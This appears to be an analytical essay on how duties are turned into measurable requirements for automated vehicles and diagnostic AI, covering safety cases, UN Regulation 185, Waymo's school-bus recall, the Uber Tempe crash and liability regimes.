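In aviation, medicine and rail, the measurable requirements kept the part of the professional duty that comes before a recognisable harm and made it the same for every machine, but they left out much of what the duty covers. For example, the *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, which applies to unmanned aircraft, covers only avoiding crewed aircraft. It leaves out other drones, birds, terrain and bad weather, which a pilot also avoids as part of the job.

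An eye doctor who looks for retinopathy may also notice signs of other eye diseases. In the IDx-DR trial, the system did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma, though they stress that the trial wasn't designed to measure this. The numbers are small, but two in 819 would be about 2,400 people in a million patients.

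The train experiments used cubes on straight track and measured only whether the driver had seen the cube. They did not test the driver's judgment about what an object is and what it will do. For example, a driver may sound the horn for a child playing near the line but ignore a track worker who has already stepped back.

The sources of the limits also matter. The "well clear" boundary came from a collision risk, so it doesn't depend on what a pilot can see. IDx-DR's targets came from discussions with a regulator and were higher than the measured performance of many doctors. A limit based on train drivers would reflect their weaknesses, including a detection distance of under 60 metres at night. Infrared cameras might do much better in the dark, but a requirement based only on drivers would give a manufacturer no reason to fit them.

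### Designing to the threshold

Once a duty is expressed as a number, manufacturers can aim for the number and neglect the duty. A train that sounded its horn continuously would never miss an obstacle, so it would meet a requirement that covered detection alone. If the test used orange cubes on straight track, a developer could train a system to recognise only those. And if the pass mark were 85 percent sensitivity, a company would gain nothing in the approval test by reaching 95 percent.

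Some of this is avoidable. The IDx-DR trial required specificity as well as sensitivity, so a system that referred everyone would have failed. The aviation researchers likewise considered both disruption and collision risk. An authority can also keep its test cases secret and vary them, which makes it harder to build a system that works only in the test. None of these steps helps with something nobody thought to measure, such as glaucoma.

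Unstated judgment is also a problem because nobody can audit it. Patients could not know that their ophthalmologist might miss two cases in three until researchers compared doctors' findings with a fixed standard. A pilot who passes too close to another aircraft can always say that the distance looked safe to her. A written limit may be wrong, but people can discover the error and argue for a better limit, as RTCA's committee members did.

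This is a good reason to write the number down, but it gives much less support for treating the number as the whole duty. A clinic that uses IDx-DR can still occasionally send patients for a full eye examination, and is more likely to do so if staff know that "not detected" refers only to one disease, above a set severity, in photographs of part of the retina.

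## Showing that a system meets its specification

A manufacturer that has specified what its machine must do still has to convince other people that the machine does it. Engineers can test a batch of brake discs until they fail. But to test software trained on examples to recognise pedestrians, they first have to turn a rule about the road into a rule about pictures, and the new rule may leave out part of the original.

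### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) follows one rule through these steps for a self-driving car used in British towns during the day. The rule for the whole vehicle is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where Ego is the car under study. This rule would be the same for a car with no learned software.

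The next step assigns requirements to the object-detection component. It must identify everyone on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away from it. It may miss a person in at most one of every five video frames, and it must locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

The 50 metres depends on the brakes. The researchers assume that the car travels at 60 km/h, loses about 20 km/h each second, and needs about 50 metres to stop. These figures don't fit together, because a car that brakes that hard stops in 25 metres. The difference matters, since any distance the brakes don't use is available for seeing the pedestrian and predicting what she will do:

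| Braking | Distance to stop from 60 km/h | Distance left from 50 m | Time left at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s² | 50 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| 4 m/s² | 35 m | 15 m | 0.9 s |
| 5.6 m/s² (20 km/h each second) | 25 m | 25 m | 1.5 s |

Passengers would prefer the first row, but it leaves the software no time at all.

The researchers avoid most of the prediction problem by assuming that anyone within a metre of the crossing means to cross. They accept that the car will sometimes stop unnecessarily. The specification also permits a position error of half a metre, so the car may measure a woman 80 centimetres from the crossing as 1.3 metres away and drive on. To stop for everyone within a metre, the car would have to stop for anyone it measures as within 1.5 metres. This would add unnecessary stops, because some of those people are really 2 metres away.

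Because the component is a neural network, the researchers also wrote requirements for the pictures it learns from. The pictures must show the kinds of crossing found on British roads, at long enough distances and in all the weather the car's domain includes. When people label the pictures, the box they draw around a pedestrian must contain her whole body and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary. If a box left out an outstretched arm, the network could seem to meet the 50-centimetre rule while breaking it.

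A public dataset called JAAD failed many of these requirements. Its makers had filmed in North America and Eastern Europe, so it contained no Pelican crossings (a British type with signals that pedestrians operate). It also had no fog and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The researchers trained a network on it anyway and measured the share of pedestrians it missed, averaged over stricter and looser settings for false alarms:

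| Pedestrian's height in the picture | Missed when in full view | Missed when more than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.5% | 19.1% |

Distant people look small, so the network was worst at the distance where the car has to decide whether to brake. It was an experimental network from 2020, and these rates are little evidence of how cars now on the road perform. The exercise is better evidence that data requirements are worth writing, since the researchers could check most of them without training a network. They couldn't check the one-in-five rule, because they had no system for following a person from frame to frame.

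### Why a learned component is hard to budget for

Engineers often divide the failures they can tolerate among the parts of a system. Suppose a car may fail to stop when it should at no more than 10 crossings in a million, and its designers allow 6 of those failures for perception, 3 for prediction and 1 for the brakes. The brake supplier can test against its share, since brakes wear in much the same way whoever is crossing.

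Suppose the perception network misses one adult in a million and one child in 5,000. If 2 percent of pedestrians are children, it misses about 5 people in a million, which is within its allowed failure rate. On a street outside a school, where half the pedestrians are children, the same network misses about 100 in a million. Its failure rate depends on who crosses the road, so the designers can't fix that rate in advance.

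Misses also tend to cluster. If a network missed 1 percent of frames at random, it would miss the same person five frames in a row only once in ten billion tries. But a man in a dark coat against a dark hedge looks almost the same a thirtieth of a second later, so a network that misses him once will probably miss him again. In the worst case, a 1 percent miss rate means that the car never detects one pedestrian in a hundred. A second sensor helps only if it misses different people.

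Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, add that engineers generally can't measure a model's risk directly. They can count its errors, but the count doesn't show how dangerous each error is. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than one that reads it as 70. The count also depends on how the correct answers were decided. In a study they cite, the error count for the same model for reading retinal images was 30 percent lower when three specialists settled the correct answers by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

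One way around these difficulties is to give the learned component less to do. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it with ordinary sensors and signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the programmed part would detect those the network misses. At 60 km/h, however, it would detect them too late for the car to stop, since braking at 8 m/s² over 10 metres, with no delay, only reduces the speed to 39 km/h. An obstacle detector also can't tell that someone at the kerb is waiting to cross, so the car still needs the network to stop in time.

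### What the main methods add

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera. A camera can also work as designed and still fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures of this kind. Engineers search for the conditions that trigger them, then improve the design or exclude those conditions from the system's operating domain. They also have to look for triggers that nobody has thought of, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

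UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists what the case must address, including maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. If the car at the crossing needs a clean lens, the manufacturer has to explain who cleans it and what happens if they forget.

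The University of York's AMLAS method, from Hawkins and colleagues, covers a single learned component. Its first version divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with a written argument. Engineers keep the final verification data separate from the development data. If a test fails, they may have to go back and change the data or even the requirement.

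AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements it receives are correct. If nobody has asked how the car should treat a child who runs back for a dropped toy, even a perfect argument about the network won't reveal the omission. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system and its surroundings. The current edition is version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026).

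*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency brake. It requires the learned part to recognise pedestrians well enough and, to avoid needless braking, to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. These requirements can conflict, because the filter could also reject a pedestrian who doesn't resemble anything in the training data, perhaps because she is wearing a carnival costume.

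A formal inspection, in which people review documents by a set procedure, provided the evidence that these two requirements captured what the vehicle needed. This method is reasonable, but even a careful safety case then depends, at its most important step, on reviewers agreeing that requirements written about images are equivalent to the requirements for driving on the road.

### Regulation 185 and its global counterpart

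The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make the safety case central to approval. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Both require a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, auditors must check it. The manufacturer also has to:

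- make a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible;
- fit a device that records safety-relevant data;
- monitor the vehicles in service and report how they perform.

The rules mostly lack fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority can still run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims.

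Regulation 185 can enter into force around January 30, 2027 at the earliest, not in roughly one month as UN News expected. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the draft on July 30. Under the treaty, the draft is adopted and enters into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. GTR 26 applies to manufacturers only when a country writes it into its own rules. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until July 31, 2027.

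CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) presents the suppliers' argument for this approach, that it judges outcomes and favours no technology. This is an advantage, because regulators who wrote fixed tests for every kind of vehicle would always be catching up. Regulation 157's formula for a car that cuts in, for example, is useful on a motorway but irrelevant to a shuttle crossing a hospital car park at 15 km/h. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance figure, and no single figure could cover both the shuttle and the motorway car.

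The company that writes the safety case wants approval, and it knows the system much better than the examiner does. Mutual recognition adds to the problem, because a manufacturer can apply in a country whose authority accepts weak arguments and then sell in other countries that apply the regulation.

In papers for a UN meeting in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. In the same set of papers, Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Engineers can't divide such a system's permitted errors between perception and prediction, because it has no separate components for them. They also have trouble reproducing what it did or finding the cause of a crash. The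 manufacturer can still test the whole car at a crossing, but can give an examiner much less evidence that the result will hold elsewhere.

Adding a small set of fixed tests to the safety case would meet part of the objection. China has moved in that direction. Its representative said that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds "more detailed provisions". China will still review safety cases, so its approach differs from the UN's only in degree.

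China requires a skin-detecting steering wheel at Level 2. An inspector can easily check that the wheel works, and can refuse approval if it doesn't. The drawback of such a detailed provision is that a company with a camera that measured attention better than any wheel would still have to fit the wheel.

### How much road testing can prove

It might seem simpler to let the cars drive and count the crashes. For deaths, this takes an enormous distance. Suppose human drivers have r = 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States. If a system had the same rate and its crashes were independent, the chance of driving m miles without a fatal one would be

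P = e^(−rm).

To rule out a rate that high at 95 percent confidence, P must be no more than 0.05, so

m = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that pace, driving the required 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. A single fatal crash in that time, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

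The test is also very hard on good systems:

| Fatal crash rate compared with human drivers | Chance of no fatal crash in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One-tenth | 74% |

A system twice as safe as people would fail the test more than three times out of four. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies update their software many times over such a distance. Miles driven by an older version are evidence about a newer one only if the manufacturer can argue that nothing important got worse.

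Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide enough data sooner. In December 2025 Waymo claimed to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Its cars had passed 100 million miles that July. The figure is the company's own, from a statement about a recall, and such a ratio can rest on few crashes. If the cars had 2 of these crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 24, the observed ratio would be 12, but with so few crashes the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to about 100.

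The comparison also depends on the human driving used as the benchmark. Waymo chooses its streets and can keep its cars off the road in a storm, so a fair benchmark has to come from similar roads and weather. People don't report every minor crash, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The average driver is a lower standard than a careful one, but probably not by enough to explain a twelvefold difference. If careful drivers crash about half as often as average, as in the earlier invented example, a car that crashes one-twelfth as often as average still crashes only about one-sixth as often as they do.

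A lower injury rate would be an important result, but it wouldn't show that the cars meet each of their requirements, because a car can break a rule many times before anyone gets hurt. Regulators therefore want manufacturers to track warning signs too. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. Comparing this distance in a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen case of normal driving would correctly identify the crash about 88 percent of the time. But this measure could miss a violation such as driving past a stopped school bus on an open road, because the car may have plenty of space in front of it.

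### The school buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus is ready to go. Waymo had designed its cars to stop. The cars also had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains how these two aims conflicted. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The features for priority vehicles predated the release but had not caused this behaviour before.

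Getting out of the way and staying stopped for the bus are each sensible aims, but the cars lacked an effective rule about which comes first. Waymo supplied one, so a car no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped. The new prediction software may well have predicted better than the old, and it could have passed a test of that component alone. Testing the whole car beside a stopped bus before each release would have had a good chance of revealing the fault.

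Monitoring found the fault, but not immediately. The first event that Waymo later traced to it was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated its fleet between November 5 and 17. It filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault.

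*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by January, some of them after the update meant to stop them. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off the buses. This narrower domain would have removed most of the risk while engineers worked on the software. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times.

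The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the later cases, which had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly, but the assistant's answer was wrong and the software treated it as permission to proceed. A specification for this case would have to state how accurate assistants must be, and whether one person's "No" is enough to let the car proceed when its cameras show flashing red lights.

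Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Waymo's car may not have done badly compared with ordinary drivers in Austin, but it failed to meet the standard of a careful driver or of Texas law.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency noted that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it, and schools were closed for the summer during part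 of that time.

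## Who answers when a transferred function fails

When a Waymo car illegally passed a bus in Austin, several people's decisions contributed, including those of the remote assistant and whoever let the car act on a single answer. A human driver would have made all these decisions herself, so a police officer would know whom to fine.

Under one simple rule, liability follows the function, so whoever takes over the job of stopping for school buses is liable when the car doesn't stop. But software can't pay a fine or serve a sentence, so the rule works only if a person or company behind the software can fairly be held liable.

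### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that for some machines there is no such person or company. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the description, the manufacturer is responsible.
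3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, and a neural network stores them in a form nobody can read. The manufacturer can neither predict nor fully check what it will do.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it has more information than she does, reacts too fast, or works where no expert is available.
5. People won't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.
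6. Some harms will therefore come from actions over which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

The manual in the second step is a kind of specification, and it doesn't have to be written down. For example, everyone knows roughly what a candle does, so someone who burns down her house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

Matthias's example of a learning machine is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will get shorter over time, but it could not have predicted this delay.

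The third step is weaker than it looks because it doesn't distinguish machines that keep learning after their sale from machines that are merely hard to interpret. Many systems now in use stay fixed between updates. A contractor locked IDx-DR's software for its trial, and Waymo changed how its cars behaved near school buses by releasing a new version. Even if nobody can interpret a fixed system's network, the manufacturer can test the exact version it sells and measure how often and in which conditions that version fails.

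Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer, since a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but a designer can still be responsible for an earlier decision. Although the lift company didn't choose to strand the executive, it chose to sell lifts without a rule that nobody waits longer than, say, five minutes. Such a rule would hold whatever the lifts learned. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers.

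The company that deploys a machine also decides where it works, how many people supervise it and when to withdraw it. To make these choices, the company needs a reasonable idea of what kinds of error to expect, but it does not need to be able to predict individual errors.

Institutions can also deal with harms for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a law can separate them by requiring a company to compensate a victim even if the company did nothing wrong. In a similar arrangement he describes, society bears the cost when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole through no one's fault, and it spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

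These replies leave a smaller gap in responsibility. Suppose a company tests its car thoroughly and publishes its limits, but the car still kills a man because it fails to recognise him in a carnival costume. Perhaps nobody deserves moral blame for his death. The same is true when a well-made tyre bursts and kills someone, yet few people think tyres pose a serious moral problem.

Even when someone is at fault, it can be hard to establish who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to ascribe responsibility afterwards. If forty engineers each made a small decision that contributed to a crash, an investigator may be unable to say whose decision mattered. Recording who approved each requirement would help, though not in cases where no one was at fault.

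### Blame for the nearest person

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while the anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be held responsible. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation.

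In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators shut off pumps supplying emergency cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. A pipe had also been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Early news coverage nevertheless focused on human error.

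In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. At the steepest angles, the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the readings as invalid. The warning resumed whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

Elish attributes the pilots' position partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a confusing handover then causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its specification, so the failure can only be the pilot's. A specification that covers the machine but not how people cope with it can thus create a crumple zone.

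Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the error only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish thinks a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over, is more likely to form right after a dramatic accident, before much is known about its causes.

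She chose these accidents to explain a concept, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. She accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accidents, and she studies public perceptions more than court rulings.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her while a safety driver sat at the wheel.

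The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives its changing interpretations:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
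| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travelling along the next lane or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross there, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

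The car was about 108 metres away when it detected her, which left plenty of room to stop. Braking from 44 mph at a moderate 4 m/s² takes 49 metres.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when preventing the collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s². Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies. During that second, the system checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to act, but it didn't alert her. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

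The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. At the start of the one-second delay, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. Uber's rule didn't allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

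The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. Uber's procedures told her to watch the road and keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were following the procedures.

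The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing factors: Uber assessed risk poorly, supervised its drivers weakly and had no measures against complacency, Herzberg crossed while impaired by drugs, and Arizona didn't oversee testing sufficiently. The agency doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

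According to Elish, Tempe's police chief told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The responsibility gap hardly appears in this case. The flickering classifications may have been hard to predict, but people chose to discard the tracking history, delay the braking and disable the Volvo's safety systems. Uber changed these choices after the crash, so they were within its control.

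The crumple zone fits better, though not perfectly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the safety driver could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen, but she was watching a show. Her conviction doesn't seem misplaced, but it seems lopsided that she alone faced criminal punishment for a death to which her employer had contributed in several ways. Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people do badly, and had seldom used the camera that could have shown she wasn't doing it.

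### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can assign each party a share of the fault, whereas a criminal court can't convict someone of part of an offence. A civil jury divided fault in this way after a crash in Florida in April 2019. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's assistance system, bent down to pick up his phone. His Model S went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

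In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault and the driver 67 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver had a duty to watch the road. If liability followed the function, he alone would have been liable. The jury's division of liability between him and Tesla is closer to the HAVEit researchers' idea that responsibility should reflect how much control each party had, since Tesla had decided what the system would do if its driver stopped paying attention.

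Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was still pending in November 2026. Tesla argued that month that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that defects contributed to the collision and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

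Much of this dispute is about whether a manufacturer has to design for careless drivers. One can blame a man for reaching for his phone at 62 mph and still think Tesla should have expected some drivers to do it. If inattention is predictable, a specification for a Level 2 system is incomplete without a requirement for how the car responds to it. Tesla could reasonably answer that every car depends on its driver, and that no one sues the maker of an ordinary car when a driver looks at his phone. That answer is weaker if the system, or the way Tesla described it, made the driver more likely to look away.

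The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total award to about $172 million. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. That is a reason to worry about the size of the award, but it has little to do with whether Tesla was partly at fault.

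### Three national approaches

Britain, China and the United States all generally treat the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car as its driver. They differ more once the system does the driving:

| | While the system assists | While the system drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The driver | A company that the government has authorised |
| China | The driver | The producer or importer, under a draft law |
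| United States | The driver, sometimes together with the manufacturer | Whoever state law and the courts hold liable |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, she isn't criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She keeps other duties, such as making sure children wear seat belts, and she loses the protection if she fails to respond to a takeover request within the permitted time.

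The company behind the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", has to keep the car's driving up to the legal standard. If it doesn't, regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

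China's Supreme People's Court published a ruling in February 2026 that switching on a driver-assistance system does not make the system the driver. Fakti.bg reports that the case involved a drunk man in Zhejiang Province who went to prison after he turned on his car's assistance system, hung a weight on the wheel to fool its sensors and fell asleep while the car was moving. The ruling doesn't necessarily prevent a victim from suing a manufacturer over a defect.

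*China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) reports that a draft Chinese traffic law would move liability to the carmaker while a Level 3 system is active. The draft passed its first review on August 25, 2026. A commentary on a Chinese car site, *关于自动驾驶新规来了，激活后违法事故车企全担责* (车快评, 2026), reports that the producer or importer would "accept handling" (接受处理) of crashes and violations that happen while the automated system is active.

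The commentator interprets this as full liability for the company. The phrase could be narrower, meaning for example that the company deals with the police and any penalties while other rules determine who compensates the victim. The commentator also expects the driver to remain liable if she ignores a takeover request or uses the system on a road where it isn't approved. These exceptions seem plausible, but they are one writer's reading of a draft that may still change.

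The United States has no federal statute on liability for self-driving cars. According to a legal advisory in the National Law Review, victims rely on state law, including ordinary claims for negligence and defective products. They might argue that a car's design failed to predict what a pedestrian would do, that a sensor was faulty, or that the manufacturer didn't explain the limits of the operational design domain. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, but it would not create liability rules or protect compliant manufacturers from lawsuits.

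California filled one gap on July 1, 2026, when police gained the power to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator of a driverless car that commits a traffic violation, such as an illegal U-turn. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles considers these notices when it decides on permits, so repeated violations could cost a company more than a series of traffic fines.

The American approach can adapt to a case such as Benavides, in which both parties contributed to the crash. But it is slow, and the result is hard to predict. The crash happened in 2019, the verdict came in 2025, and the parties were still arguing in late 2026. The British and Chinese rules set out in advance who is liable, but they draw a sharp boundary between assisted and automated driving. If an assisted car and an automated car made the same mistake at the same junction, only the person in the assisted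 car would face prosecution.

Clear liability may also influence what companies build. In the United States, both the manufacturer and the driver can face claims if a Level 3 handover fails. The National Law Review reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of this risk. The law has worked well if a company withdraws a system because it can't show that the handovers are safe, but people lose a useful product if a company withdraws a safe system because jury decisions are unpredictable.

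### Liability for a diagnosis

The handover is simpler with diagnostic software, because no clinician reads the images. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Having an expert check each result would not solve the problem, since the program is meant for places that have no expert.

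The argument for making the developer liable is that it is better placed to prevent errors and compensate for them than the people who use the system. A family doctor who uses IDx-DR may be unable to judge a retinal photograph herself, and the assistant who takes the photographs may have had four hours of training. If either were liable for a missed diagnosis, she would be blamed for a failure she had little control over. The developer chose the threshold and the training data, can compare failures across many clinics, and can buy insurance. IDx-DR's manufacturer already accepts liability in its contracts for the system's diagnoses.

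Accepting liability for "errors" leaves open which errors count. At the accuracy measured in the trial, IDx-DR would miss about 31 people with the disease in every 1,000 patients like those tested. A developer who is liable only when the software performs worse than specified would owe those 31 people nothing, because the specification allows for these misses. A developer who is liable for every harmful miss has to include the cost of claims in its price. If one miss in 50 led to a claim of $200,000, this would add about $124 per patient. Liability for every harmful miss protects patients better and gives the developer a reason to exceed the approved sensitivity, but the higher price could mean that fewer clinics offer the test.

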